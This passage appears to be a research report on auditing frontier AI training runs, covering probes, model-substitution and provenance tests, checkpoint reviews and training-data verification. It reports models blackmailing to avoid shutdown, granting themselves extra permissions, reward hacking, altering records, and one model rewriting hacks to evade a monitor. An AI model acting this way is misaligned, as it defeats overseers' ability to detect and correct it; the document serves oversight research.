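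Part of the apparent contradiction between these results and the auditing game comes from how the tools are labeled. The successful tools in AuditBench count as black-box, but they require control over the raw format of the model's input, which a chat product doesn't offer. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that the investigator often failed to turn good evidence from the internal tools into the right guess, and they expect stronger investigators to do better. An auditor should ask for control over the input format first, since it exposes much less than access to activations does.

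No tool worked well on the hardest models, which had learned their behaviour from example conversations and had the stronger training against confessing; the average success rate on these was 22.2%. All 56 models acquired their hidden behaviour through narrow fine-tuning, which may leave clearer traces than an objective that develops over a whole training run.

### Trading access for queries and compute

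Goyal and colleagues asked how far an auditor could make up for shallow access with more queries or more computing. They simulated three kinds of audit, each with a small neural network called a probe acting as the auditor. They varied how many of the target model's layers the probe had access to, how many queries it got and how many parameters it had, then measured its performance for every combination.

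The first audit used the probe to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups of people. It covered 1,650 small classifiers, trained on synthetic data to have a wide range of gaps. The second audit used the probe to detect manipulation in another 1,500 classifiers, where the developer sometimes answered a query with the model's response to a different input. The third used it to detect lying by four language models, Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B and Qwen 72B. The lies came from conversations in which the model was instructed to deceive.

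The last two audits use AUROC, the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen lie (or manipulated answer) as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest answer. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| | Fairness gap | Manipulated answers | Lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure | Average error of the estimate | AUROC | AUROC |
| Effect of deeper access | Error falls by 0.01 to 0.03 | +0.08 from the raw score, +0.06 from the last hidden layer, +0.05 from the first | +0.13 from the last hidden layer, 0.01 or less from each deeper one |
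| Effect of more queries | Error falls by 0.04 to 0.10 with larger probes | Helps up to about 100 per model | From 100 to 3,000: +0.17 without hidden layers, +0.06 with them |
| Effect of a larger probe | Error falls by 0.02 to 0.10 | Little beyond the smallest probes | At most +0.035 with 3,000 conversations |

The pattern makes sense because a fairness gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, so the outputs contain everything the auditor needs. Looking inside the model is a poor substitute for running more queries. If the model's output is "yes" for about half of each group, the measured gap has a standard error of 10 percentage points with 50 queries per group and 1 point with 5,000.

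A manipulated answer that is only a yes or no doesn't show which input produced it, so probes that saw only the prediction stayed at about 0.50 no matter how many queries or parameters they had. Access to the first hidden layer helped because that layer is closest to the input and still holds information that later layers have lost.

Lie detection falls in between. With 3,000 conversations but no hidden layers, the probes reached an AUROC of 0.90. With one hidden layer, they reached 0.92 on only 100 conversations and 0.98 on 3,000. A developer unwilling to reveal a layer could therefore offer more conversations instead, with only a small loss in audit quality. Goyal and colleagues call resources that can replace each other fungible, and suggest that auditors and companies negotiate over all the resources together instead of over access alone. However, how well one resource can replace another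 depends on the model. With only the text of the replies, the AUROC was 0.91 for Gemma but 0.78 for Mistral.

Simulated audits like these have serious limits. The example model is about a billion times larger than each classifier, which has only 865 parameters. The probes were trained on thousands of answers already labeled as honest or not, which a real auditor rarely has. The figures for the best combinations are somewhat inflated, because Goyal and colleagues plot the best of 64 attempts on the test data.

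The lie detectors also did badly on lies unlike those they were trained on. With the most data and full access, the average AUROC was 0.99 on familiar kinds of lies but 0.67 on new kinds. Training on more conversations often made the result on new kinds slightly worse, probably because the probes were learning the peculiarities of one type of lie. An auditor can't know in advance what kind of lie a frontier model might tell, so 0.67 is the more relevant figure.

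### Do customers get the model the auditor tested?

An auditor can check from outside whether the public service runs the tested model by saving that model's answers to a private set of prompts and later sending the same prompts to the service. The answers won't match exactly even if the developer is honest. Cai and colleagues compared public services with their own copies of two open models on 100 prompts, with random sampling switched off, and never got an exact match, probably because of differences in chips and software.

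The auditor therefore has to compare overall patterns, which can miss small changes. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish text generated by four models from text generated by copies of those models compressed to 8-bit numbers. The classifiers were right about 50% of the time, no better than guessing. Token probabilities are much more sensitive to such changes, but they also vary a little with hardware and software, and not every service provides them.

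False accusations are as much of a problem as missed substitutions. In *CertClaim*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran six existing tests on an honest service that used the promised model, Qwen3.5-27B, in nine legitimate configurations. Every test wrongly flagged the service as using a different model in at least one configuration, and three did so every time the service switched reasoning off. Collecting more data makes these false accusations more likely, because the configurations do behave differently and a larger sample makes the differences easier to detect.

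One of those tests, from *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026), has the same weakness. It flagged 78% of real substitutions and only 8% of small changes in randomness, but also 61% of changes in reasoning effort. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026), which covers 16 models from 10 families, counts false alarms only for services in a reference configuration and treats changed settings separately. An auditor should check whether a published error rate refers to the reference configuration or to changed settings.

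Lu and colleagues include the list of permitted configurations in the claim they test. They run coding tasks through the promised model in each configuration, then compare the service's behaviour with each set of results. For each comparison, they shuffle the two sets together 1,999 times and count how often the shuffled sets differ by at least as much as the originals. They reject the claim only if every permitted configuration fails. For Qwen3.5-27B, this cut the false accusation rate from 68.6% to 1.4% on the same evidence. The average AUROC was 0.992 across 18 settings, some with recent closed models such as GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, but 0.877 when the substitute was a blend of the promised model and a close relative.

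For closed models, Lu and colleagues treat the developer's own service as genuine. This can catch a dishonest reseller, but not a developer that serves something other than what the auditor tested. To detect such a switch, the auditor has to record the reference answers during the audit, in every configuration the developer intends to use.

Cai and colleagues conclude that no software method available in 2025 could reliably catch a determined cheat. Secure enclaves are more promising. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes that one enclave run the audit and sign a statement that ties the result to hashes of the model and the test. When the model is deployed, another enclave checks its hash and runs the model only if the hash matches. The enclaves would also have to check the system prompt and filters.

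The protection requires little extra computing. When Cai and colleagues ran an 8-billion-parameter model on one H100 with 64 simultaneous requests, the protection reduced output speed by less than 3%. Frontier models are larger, however, and run across many chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimated that such checks were one to four years away and left open whether existing AI chips could be made secure enough. Customers would also have to trust the chip's manufacturer.

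### Did the model come from someone else's weights?

A developer that says it trained a model from scratch may have started from another company's weights. An auditor can check this most directly by comparing the two models' weights. The units within a layer have no natural order, so the auditor can renumber one model's units at random to get many versions that would have been equally likely to come out of training. If the two models resemble each other much more closely with their units in the original order than after renumbering, they almost certainly share an ancestor. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) used such tests to confirm that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, derives from Meta's Llama 2-70B.

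An auditor who can only query the suspect model can compare its answers with those of the supposed parent and of unrelated control models. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) treats an unusually high rate of agreement with the parent as evidence of descent. But models can agree for other reasons. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that independently trained models with similar data sometimes behave more alike than a model and its descendant.

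Kuditipudi and colleagues avoid this problem by using the order of the training data. Developers normally shuffle their text before training, and a model retains text from late in training slightly better than text from early on. The auditor asks the developer of the supposed parent model for all or part of the order, then measures the probability the suspect model assigns to each passage. If later passages tend to be more probable, that is evidence that the suspect derives from that particular run. An independently trained model could show the same trend only by chance, even if it was trained on exactly the same text.

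The trend is faint, with correlations between 0.001 and 0.1, so the auditor needs many passages. A correlation of 0.01 over 10,000 passages is weak evidence, because chance produces one at least that large about 16% of the time. Over a million passages, that probability falls to about 1 in 10^23. Kuditipudi and colleagues tested more than 40 fine-tuned descendants of the open models Pythia and OLMo. In all but six cases, the probability that chance would produce a correlation at least as large as the one they found was at most 1 in 100 million.

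They also found an error in a developer's records by accident. According to the documentation, one Pythia model was trained on a dataset with the duplicates removed. But the model's memorization follows the order of the version with duplicates, and the probability of that happening by chance is about 1 in 10^60.

### What the finished model can't show

The Pythia discovery depended on having the order of the training data as well as the model. Without such records, an auditor can say very little about why a model behaves as it does. A high programming score could come from general skill or from having seen the questions in training, and a polite refusal could come from careful safety training or from a few examples added the week before. The auditor also can't determine from the weights how much compute the developer used, because a better training method can reach the same loss with less.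 Tests on earlier checkpoints can at least show when an ability appeared.

How a model behaves outside tests is just as hard to establish. In March 2025, Apollo Research reported that Claude Sonnet 3.7 often recognised when it was in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developer intends. Charnock and colleagues mention a similar concern about Claude Sonnet 4.5, which might have shown a low rate of deception in tests because it behaved well or because it recognised the tests. Reading the model's raw reasoning helps a little, since the auditor can count how often the model writes that it suspects a test, but a model may suspect one without writing it down.

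A model may behave differently when it detects a test, so good test results are less convincing than bad ones. A single deception refutes the claim that a model never deceives, whether or not it detected the test, but a long run of good behaviour shows only how it behaves in situations it may recognise as tests. To find out how it behaves with ordinary users, the auditor would need records of real conversations.

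## Examining checkpoints and the record of post-training

The finished model is the last of many versions. If the developer kept earlier ones, an auditor can run the same tests on them to find out when a behaviour appeared, whether it later disappeared, and what the developer trained the model on in between. For post-training, the auditor also needs records of the data, the rewards and the decisions staff made.

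### What earlier checkpoints reveal

The example run has 1,000 pretraining checkpoints. If an ability appears once and then stays, the auditor can find the two consecutive checkpoints between which it appeared by repeatedly halving the range, which takes about ten tests. If each test uses a million short prompts at $2,800, the search costs $28,000. The model trained on about 80 million of the run's 80 billion documents between those two checkpoints, so the auditor has about a thousandth of the text to search for a cause.

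Halving doesn't work for a behaviour that comes and goes, because after a clean result in the middle the auditor still doesn't know which half to search. The auditor has to test at regular intervals. Testing every 20th checkpoint would cost about $140,000 and catch any behaviour that lasts for at least 20 checkpoints. Pretraining checkpoints are also awkward to test because they continue text instead of answering questions. The auditor has to write each test as a passage to complete, or briefly fine-tune each checkpoint first, which may change its behaviour.

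A full series of checkpoints can show when a pattern in a model's behavior emerged during training. In 2023, Stella Biderman and colleagues released the Pythia models, with 154 checkpoints for each of 16 models, the largest with 12 billion parameters. The researchers tested whether the models did better on questions whose key terms were common in the training text. In models with at least 2.8 billion parameters, this link appeared only after about 65,000 of the 143,000 training steps, and it was largely absent from smaller models. The final checkpoints alone would have shown that the link existed, but not when it began.

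Some behaviours fade before training ends. OpenAI describes a coding model that discovered two reward hacks, ways of getting a high score without doing the task, during training. Each hack affected nearly all the training environments (the tasks, with their tools and graders) and appears as a large spike in OpenAI's chart of the run. An auditor who tested only checkpoints outside the spikes could have missed both. IST's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* gives a similar example. According to Anthropic, nearly all the severe incidents with Claude Mythos Preview came from earlier internal versions, and the final model was greatly improved, though not completely free of reckless and deceptive behaviour.

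If misbehaviour falls between checkpoints, the developer may have removed the tendency or taught the model to hide it. The training between those checkpoints can help the auditor tell which happened. If the developer repaired a faulty grader, cheating probably declined because it no longer earned reward. If the developer added examples of more innocent-looking reasoning, concealment becomes more plausible. The auditor should also check whether the model started mentioning tests at about the time its behaviour improved, which would suggest that it had learned to recognise them.

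All this assumes that the developer hands over the real checkpoints. If the developer publishes a hash of each checkpoint when saving it, it can't alter the checkpoints later without detection. To test whether one checkpoint led to the next, the auditor would have to replay the training between them.

### Apollo Research's argument

Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) argues that outsiders should routinely examine all of post-training, including checkpoints, rollouts, environments, rewards, fine-tuning data and the developer's response to warning signs. The main purpose is to detect scheming, in which a model covertly pursues misaligned goals and hides its intentions or abilities from its developers. Apollo limits the argument to goals that stay fairly stable across conversations and are ambitious enough to lead to a loss of human control.

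The argument runs as follows:

1. A scheming model can escape detection only if it chooses its moments well and its reasoning is too obscure for outsiders to predict what it would do in other situations.
2. A finished model could meet both conditions, because training may have made its reasoning obscure or pushed the visible signs out of view.
3. An earlier checkpoint may fail one of the conditions and so show the tendency openly.
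4. Tests during training can therefore catch scheming that tests of the finished model would miss.
5. Outsiders should do this work, because developers have little commercial reason to look for a problem that users can't see, and can't prove a clean result without revealing secrets.

The argument depends most on step 3. Apollo is very uncertain whether scheming is much easier to detect during training, but considers it likely and thinks even a plausible chance would justify the assessments. If a model's scheming were hidden from the moment it emerged, neither approach would find it. Nobody has yet seen a schemer emerge in a real training run, so Apollo concedes that it isn't clear how to test for one even with perfect access.

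Some indirect evidence supports step 3. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) mentions a "deceptive AI" persona that appeared in early snapshots of Claude Opus 4 and that Anthropic took steps to mitigate. Those snapshots misbehaved openly, as did the early versions of Mythos Preview. But these cases show only that ordinary misbehaviour can fade during training. Anthropic reported in April 2026 that it had seen no sign of unexpected coherent goals while training Mythos Preview.

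Detection is also harder than Step 1 suggests. An auditor can in principle detect a model that schemes clumsily, but still has to put it in a situation where it misbehaves. After a series of cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release auditing had not revealed misalignment that severe. Apollo has a stake in the proposal, since it intends to carry out such assessments itself.

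### What the developer would have to share

Apollo divides the work into three parts, which may need different specialists.

| Assessment | What the developer provides | What the auditor can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint tests | Answers and raw reasoning from intermediate checkpoints | When a tendency rose and fell |
| Data inspection | Fine-tuning data, environments, graders and rollouts | Whether training rewarded the tendency |
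| Process review | A log of what staff noticed and what they changed | How much effort went into removing visible signs |

In the simplest version of a checkpoint test, the auditor sends the developer a fixed set of tests and gets back the model's responses. Apollo thinks developers could start doing this right away. Querying the checkpoints directly is more useful, because the auditor can then follow up on strange answers.

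A data inspection can show whether behaviour seen in a checkpoint test also occurred during real training, which the test alone can't. Suppose a checkpoint pretends to share its developer's values during a test so that training won't change it. That is much more serious if it also happened in real training, where the model would have been rewarded for it repeatedly. The source of the behaviour matters too, because deleting one bad dataset is much easier than removing a slight pressure spread over hundreds of environments. Apollo worries that hurried staff will prefer the explanation that is easier to fix.

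The main obstacle is secrecy, and Apollo distinguishes two kinds of secret. Some information is valuable only in bulk. The example run's 80 trillion tokens take up about 320 terabytes as plain text, so an auditor who works on the developer's machines and can send out 100 megabytes a day would need almost 9,000 years to copy them all. Other secrets, such as a detail of the training algorithm or the source of a set of tasks, are short enough for an auditor to remember. Limiting network traffic can't protect these, so the developer has to rely on confidentiality agreements.

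Auditors often need the short secrets to make sense of the bulky data. To interpret rollouts, for example, they have to know what the algorithm optimizes and how the developer treats failed attempts. Apollo therefore suggests starting with an old run whose secrets have lost most of their value, or with the data between two neighbouring checkpoints that behave very differently. The auditor could also write instructions for an AI grader, which the developer would run on the data, returning only the scores. This protects the data best, but the auditor can't see what the grader missed.

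Apollo expects these checks to cause little delay, because the auditor can do them while training continues. Testing the finished model does delay its release.

### Branching from a checkpoint

If a behaviour appears just after the developer adds a dataset, the dataset may be the cause, or the timing may be a coincidence. The auditor can test this by branching, which means resuming training from the checkpoint before the change, once without the dataset and once with it as a control. The auditor can then compare the two models at full size without repeating the earlier training.

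The cost depends on how much training follows the branch point:

| Change to test in the example run | Cost of one branch |
|---|---|
| A fine-tuning dataset of 30 million tokens | $250 |
| The second half of reinforcement learning | $12.6 million |
| The last 5% of pretraining | $34 million |

(The reinforcement learning figure again assumes 3.75% of the pretraining compute.) An auditor can easily afford to test a small fine-tuning dataset at full size, as long as the effect is visible straight away. To test whether the effect survives reinforcement learning, the auditor has to put each branch through that stage too.

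In a branching experiment, Biderman and colleagues resumed training several Pythia models from a point near the end of their original runs, replacing masculine pronouns with feminine ones in the last 7% of the text. They found that the resulting models relied less on gender stereotypes in a benchmark.

Anthropic has also gone back to an earlier point in a production run. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the company's August 2026 account of a faulty dataset used to train Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The dataset was meant to teach the model to report bad behaviour that someone had written into its side of a conversation, but a bug also taught it to produce that behaviour. It became about twice as likely to go along with such harmful openings as Mythos Preview at a comparable stage. Anthropic found that fixing the bug largely corrected the problem, but still restarted the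 final model's training from a point before the dataset was used. Comparing results before and after the fix gives better evidence that the bug caused the problem than the comparison with Mythos Preview, which differed in other ways.

Branching can mislead because making a change late in training isn't equivalent to making it from the start. König and colleagues see this weakness both in branching and in fine-tuning experiments on memorization. Suppose an auditor tests whether the example developer's virology filter worked by branching at 95% of pretraining. If the earlier text was unfiltered, the model has already learned from it, so filtering the last 5% may make no visible difference, and the auditor could wrongly conclude that the filter is useless. Adding text late can instead exaggerate its effect, because the model has had less time to forget it.

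The learning rate is also usually low by then, so a dataset changes the weights less in a late branch than it would have earlier. As with full reruns, the auditor needs several branches of each kind to tell a real difference from chance.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. They prepared four versions of a small Claude model with different fine-tuning and put each through the same reinforcement learning. The versions that behaved better at the start still behaved better at the end, and even the baseline improved. Kutasov and colleagues took this as evidence that post-training hadn't caused the blackmail but had failed to remove a tendency left over from pretraining. However, they used only environments that target harmlessness, so the experiment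 is weak evidence about the coding and mathematics environments, which could still have contributed.

### Why reinforcement learning is harder to check

Pretraining data exists before the run starts, so a developer can publish hashes of the files in advance. In reinforcement learning, much of the data comes from the model itself, and each rollout depends on the current weights, chance, the task and the tools' responses. The developer can therefore commit to the tasks and the code beforehand, but not to the rollouts.

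It therefore has to keep a log while training runs. To reconstruct what the model learned from, an auditor would need:

- the full text of each rollout, including the reasoning and the tools' responses
- the version of the weights that produced it
- the exact input to the grader, and the reward that came back
- the version of the environment and the grader
- the training settings, and a list of rollouts the developer discarded

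Storing the rollouts isn't a serious obstacle. If the example run's reinforcement learning used 1.8e25 FLOP, and generating and training on each token took 8 FLOP per parameter, the model would have produced about 2.25 trillion tokens. That is 225 million rollouts of 10,000 tokens each, or about 9 terabytes of text, which is less than five copies of the weights. The developer could publish a hash of each batch during training. An auditor could then detect later edits, but couldn't confirm from the hashes that the optimizer had used those rollouts.

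Nobody can read 225 million rollouts, so developers use other AI models to screen them. Anthropic tested a key component of its monitoring on data with known problems. The component flagged about 90% of the reward hacks often enough that staff would have treated them as a severe issue. One hack it didn't reliably catch was a wrong answer stated so confidently that the grader accepted it. Anthropic then had Mythos Preview rewrite reliably detected hacks to make them less conspicuous. After one attempt, all of them still exceeded the threshold for a severe issue. With up to 50 attempts and access to the monitor's reasoning, about 40% fell below it. Anthropic considers the 50-attempt test unrealistically hard because it doesn't train its models against the monitor.

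An outside auditor could run a similar test by inserting known hacks into the log and counting how many the monitor detects. The result would apply only to hacks like the inserted ones, but without it, a developer's statement that monitoring found nothing is hard to interpret.

An auditor should also check the training environments. Anthropic screens them before training for flaws that a model could exploit. It has found and fixed numerous problems but acknowledges that some faulty environments got through. It also checked separately for tasks that reward seeking power and found nothing concerning. In thezvi's view, such a check works only if the model solves the task in the expected way, since an impossible task or an unnoticed shortcut may reward something different. An auditor should therefore look at rollouts, which show what the model did, as well as at the environment's design.

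### Checking the claim "we did not train on the model's reasoning"

Developers and auditors read a model's chain of thought, its written reasoning, for signs of bad intentions. If training penalizes suspicious reasoning, the model may learn to leave its intentions out of the reasoning while still acting on them. Developers therefore try to keep graders from seeing the reasoning, and an auditor would want to check whether they succeeded.

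The claim needs to be defined more precisely, because it might mean that no grader was given the reasoning, that the developer never selected fine-tuning examples based on how their reasoning looked, or that staff never changed the training because of something they read in the reasoning. An auditor can use logs and code to test the narrowest version, that no reward depended on the reasoning.

When METR reviewed Anthropic's risk report on Claude Opus 4, it asked the company to complete a checklist of assumptions, and Anthropic first indicated that training had put negligible pressure on the model's reasoning. After METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. METR also wanted to question employees who hadn't seen the company's answers, but it had interviewed only one by the time it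 published.

In April 2026, Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had given reward code access to the reasoning in about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes. The error was confined to computer use through a graphical interface, office tasks and a small set of science and engineering environments. It also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Filters with access to the reasoning had also screened some fine-tuning data taken from earlier models' transcripts.

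Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* suggests two checks, the simpler of which is to read the exact input to the grader for 100 random episodes. If 8% of episodes leak the CoT to the grader, the chance of missing them all is about 0.02%. But Anthropic had previously found a separate error that affected less than 0.01% of samples, and 100 random episodes would have at most a 1% chance of including an affected one.

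Anthropic's August 2026 report gave new estimates, which thezvi describes as lower bounds. They count the leaking episodes that the company trained on, which may be why the figure for Mythos Preview is below 8%.

| Model | Episodes with leaked reasoning | Chance that 100 random episodes include one | Episodes needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.2% | 18% | 1,500 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.27% | 24% | 1,100 |
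| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.4% | 76% | 210 |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 2.7% | 94% | 110 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 5.1% | 99.5% | 58 |

Even the hardest case in the table needs only 1,500 episodes, which a program could search for stray reasoning in seconds. Because these errors are in the environments' code, the auditor can do better by checking some episodes from every environment. That would catch an environment that always leaks, however rarely the run used it.

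Redwood's other check is to change only the reasoning in a rollout and run the grader again. If the reward changes more than it does when the grader scores the same rollout twice, the reasoning is probably reaching the grader. A program can repeat this for thousands of rollouts. Both checks depend on the developer supplying the real grader and a complete log, and the developer may be wrong about whether the log is complete. Anthropic believed several times that it had removed almost all the leaks, and then found more.

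A leak refutes the claim, but it may not have changed the model. OpenAI investigated whether it had after an automated scan of its past runs found that some graders had seen the reasoning. According to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the rollouts for GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI found no easily measurable effect of the reasoning on the grader's scores. Its measure of how well a monitor can read the model's reasoning also stayed fairly constant through the affected training. OpenAI reran the training for GPT-5.4 Instant and got the same result on that measure, but it didn't rerun the training for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

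Redwood mostly agreed with OpenAI's conclusion that serious damage was unlikely. It said the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern it would otherwise have had about deploying the models. Its main objection was that the tests could miss a rare but important effect. For example, the model might mention a desire for power in 0.1% of the affected rollouts, and the grader might penalize only those. That would be 15 rollouts per million overall, too few to move the average scores, but in a run of 225 million rollouts the model would be penalized about 3,400 times for mentioning that desire. Redwood put the chance that the leak had suppressed something of this kind at perhaps 3%.

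To narrow that down, an outsider would need to know how much reinforcement learning OpenAI did, which the company treats as commercially sensitive. OpenAI could state this in a sentence to an auditor bound by a confidentiality agreement, who could use it without publishing it. Redwood also wrote that the published evidence would not convince a reader who suspected OpenAI of selective reporting.

According to thezvi, Anthropic believes the leak made monitors substantially worse at catching its model Mythos Preview in SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can carry out a hidden task unnoticed. Anthropic reportedly saw no sign that the model's reasoning had become less faithful to its actions.

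A model's reasoning can also become misleading when no grader has seen it. Golechha, Black and Bloom, of the UK's AI Security Institute, compared two reinforcement learning runs in which open models learned to cheat at coding tasks. The model trained with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point produced reasoning that no longer matched what it did, while the model trained without the penalty reasoned faithfully. With one run of each kind, the difference could be chance. Redwood suspects that the accidental leaks aren't the main pressure on the reasoning of Anthropic's models, because training on final answers can also change how a model reasons. An auditor who confirms that no grader saw the reasoning therefore still has several other reasons to distrust it.

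### How the developer's fixes change the meaning of a test score

A process review covers the staff's decisions. When something goes wrong in post-training, staff may repair the faulty environment and go back to an earlier checkpoint, or carry on and add data to train the behaviour away. Apollo worries that many reasonable fixes can together have an effect nobody intended. If staff respond to every alarming piece of reasoning by adding examples of nicer reasoning, the result may be much the same as training on the reasoning directly.

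Picking the best of several fixes can also make a model look safer than it is. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of cases and the developer tries 20 fixes, none of which works. If the developer tests each resulting model on 200 scenarios, the best of the 20 will, on average, misbehave in only about 6% of them by luck. An auditor who sees only that model can't detect this, but one with a log of all 20 attempts can ask for a fresh test.

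Anthropic says it guards against this by separating its audits and monitors, the tests it uses to compare fixes, and its training data. It doesn't train against the audits and monitors. When they reveal a problem, staff build a small test that recreates it and use that test to compare fixes. The training data for the fix comes from a third source that resembles neither the audits and monitors nor the test. After early internal use of Mythos Preview revealed problems such as the model giving itself extra permissions, Anthropic added environments that penalize such behavior, and says it did so without repeatedly checking them against any evaluation. An auditor could verify that claim with a dated log. Apollo thinks developers would find such logs easier to share than training data, but says nobody yet knows how much of this indirect pressure is acceptable.

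Kutasov and colleagues show how much the choice of fix matters. They measured how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in three fictional scenarios, in which it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Then they trained it further on different datasets:

| Extra training data | Tokens | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Good behaviour in similar scenarios | 30 million | 15% |
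| The same, with the model explaining its ethical reasons | 30 million | 3% |
| More data of that kind | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas of their own | 3 million | 1% |

The last two models look equally safe on this test, but training on scenarios like the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. The model trained on advice, by contrast, had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour on an older version of Anthropic's audit. Its training data did not resemble the test, so its low score on the test was better evidence of a general improvement.

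The same thing happened with a released model. After Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios like those in the test, the model's blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But Kutasov and colleagues report that in situations far from that training, it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had not trained on such scenarios. These results come from one company's models and methods, and the audits can miss things too. A later post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog describes new scenarios in which frontier models altered records, hid a code change and mislabeled a transcript, despite the progress on the original blackmail test.

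Before giving a developer credit for a low score, an auditor should ask which training data resembles the test and when the developer added it. The auditor should also test the model on some scenarios the developer has never seen. If the model does well only on familiar scenarios, the developer has probably fixed little beyond its behaviour on the test.

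## Checking which data the model was trained on

To find training data that resembles a test, an auditor has to start from the developer's account of the data. Suppose the developer of the example run says that the training data included a newspaper's full archive, contained no questions from a certain biology test, and came entirely from the files the developer has listed.

Each of these claims needs different evidence. Training on the archive should have left traces in the model that the auditor can look for. The auditor can also search the listed files to check that they don't contain the biology questions, but finding none means little if the developer also trained on files it didn't list. Searching data can't rule out unlisted files. To do that, the auditor has to account for everything that changed the weights.

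### Matching stated data to checkpoints

A model predicts text it has just trained on slightly better than similar text it has never seen. The advantage peaks right after the model trains on the text, then fades. Choi and colleagues use this to test whether the stated data really led from one checkpoint to the next. For a document d and a checkpoint W, they define:

memorization(d, W) = average loss on validation text − loss on d

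Validation text is text that the developer kept out of training. Some documents are easy to predict whether or not the model has seen them, so a high score proves little. The auditor therefore looks at how much the score changes over segment i, which ends at checkpoint W_i:

jump(d, i) = memorization(d, W_i) − memorization(d, W_(i−1))

For example, the loss on a difficult document might fall from 2.50 to 2.46 nats during a segment, while the average loss on validation text falls from 2.00 to 1.99. The document's memorization score rises by 0.03, from −0.50 to −0.47. The model's loss on the document is still higher than average, but it has fallen more than the loss on unseen text.

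The test has four steps:

1. Obtain the checkpoints, the data in the order the run used it, and the validation text.
2. Draw a random sample of documents from each segment.
3. Calculate the loss on the sample and on validation text at the checkpoints before and after the segment, and at a few others nearby.
4. Check that the average jump is largest at the checkpoint that ends the segment.

Choi and colleagues trained a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters on 8.8 billion tokens of web text, saving a checkpoint every 1,000 steps for 18,000 steps. They also used Pythia models with 70 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters, because the exact order of their training data is public. With the true data, memorization was highest on average at the matching checkpoint. This pattern disappeared with a false data order.

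The jump for any one document is noisy, so the auditor needs to measure many documents. If the stated order is false, about half of a segment's documents should have a jump above the median for the whole dataset. The probability that 52% or more of 10,000 documents would do so by chance is about 1 in 30,000.

### Data the developer claims but skipped

A developer might exaggerate its training, for instance by claiming to have used safety data that it left out. To detect this, the auditor finds the jump that only 10% of validation documents fall below. Documents the model has just trained on rarely fall below this cutoff, while skipped documents do so as often as validation documents. The auditor calculates a ratio:

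λ = share of the segment's documents below the cutoff / share of validation documents below it

If 0.5% of the documents the model trained on fall below the cutoff, the ratio rises like this:

| Share of the segment skipped | Documents below the cutoff | λ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5% | 0.05 |
| 5% | 1.0% | 0.10 |
| 50% | 5.3% | 0.53 |
| 95% | 9.5% | 0.95 |

Choi and colleagues simulated the same four cases with GPT-2, sampling 1% of the data. The ratio consistently separated honest segments from those with data missing, even when only 5% was missing. The ratio is an upper limit on the missing share. A high value therefore doesn't prove that the developer skipped anything, but the auditor can use it to choose which segments to retrain. The limit was too loose to be useful for the smallest Pythia model but tight for the two larger ones.

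### Making the record hard to fake

A dishonest developer might join the early checkpoints of one run to the late checkpoints of another to hide the data behind the second run. When Choi and colleagues simulated this, the weights changed abruptly at the join, and the later checkpoints hadn't memorized the data from before it. They then smoothed the join with artificial checkpoints that blended the weights on either side. This made the validation loss look normal, but the artificial checkpoints hadn't memorized the data that had supposedly produced them.

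A more sophisticated developer could choose or reorder documents so that training on them would lead towards weights it already had. To prevent this, Choi and colleagues derive the starting weights and the data order from the documents themselves. The developer hashes every document and combines the hashes with a short random number to make a seed, which a public random generator uses to produce both. Changing one character in one document produces a completely different order, so checkpoints that fit the order are good evidence that the developer fixed the dataset before training on it. The developer has to do this before the run starts, so an auditor who arrives later can't add it.

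### Cost and blind spots

Calculating the loss on a document takes about a third as much compute as training on it. The auditor scores each segment's sample at two checkpoints, then scores two comparison samples of the same size. If each sample is 1% of the data, the total is 4 × 1% × 1/3, or 1.3% of the cost of training, which is about $9 million for the example run.

The auditor could probably spend much less, because the precision of an average depends on the size of the sample, not its share of the data. In the GPT-2 experiment, 1% of a segment was about 4.9 million tokens. Scoring that many tokens four times with the example model would cost about $55 per segment, or $55,000 for all 1,000 segments. But the example run's batches are about 160 times larger than GPT-2's, so each document has less influence on a step. The jumps may therefore be smaller, and the auditor may need larger samples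 to detect them.

More spending won't help an auditor find undisclosed data, since the auditor can only test documents it knows about. Choi and colleagues secretly added 50% more web text to one segment and, in another experiment, 5% more text from the code-sharing site GitHub. The memorization test detected neither addition, but retraining the segment revealed both. The test also can't detect a few hundred added documents, which may be enough to plant a hidden trigger.

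The effect weakens late in training, when the learning rate is low. Near the end of training, the jumps for trained and unseen text were almost indistinguishable in the smallest Pythia model, but the difference was still clear in the 1-billion-parameter model. The full procedure doesn't cover reinforcement learning, because the developer can't fix the order of the rollouts in advance.

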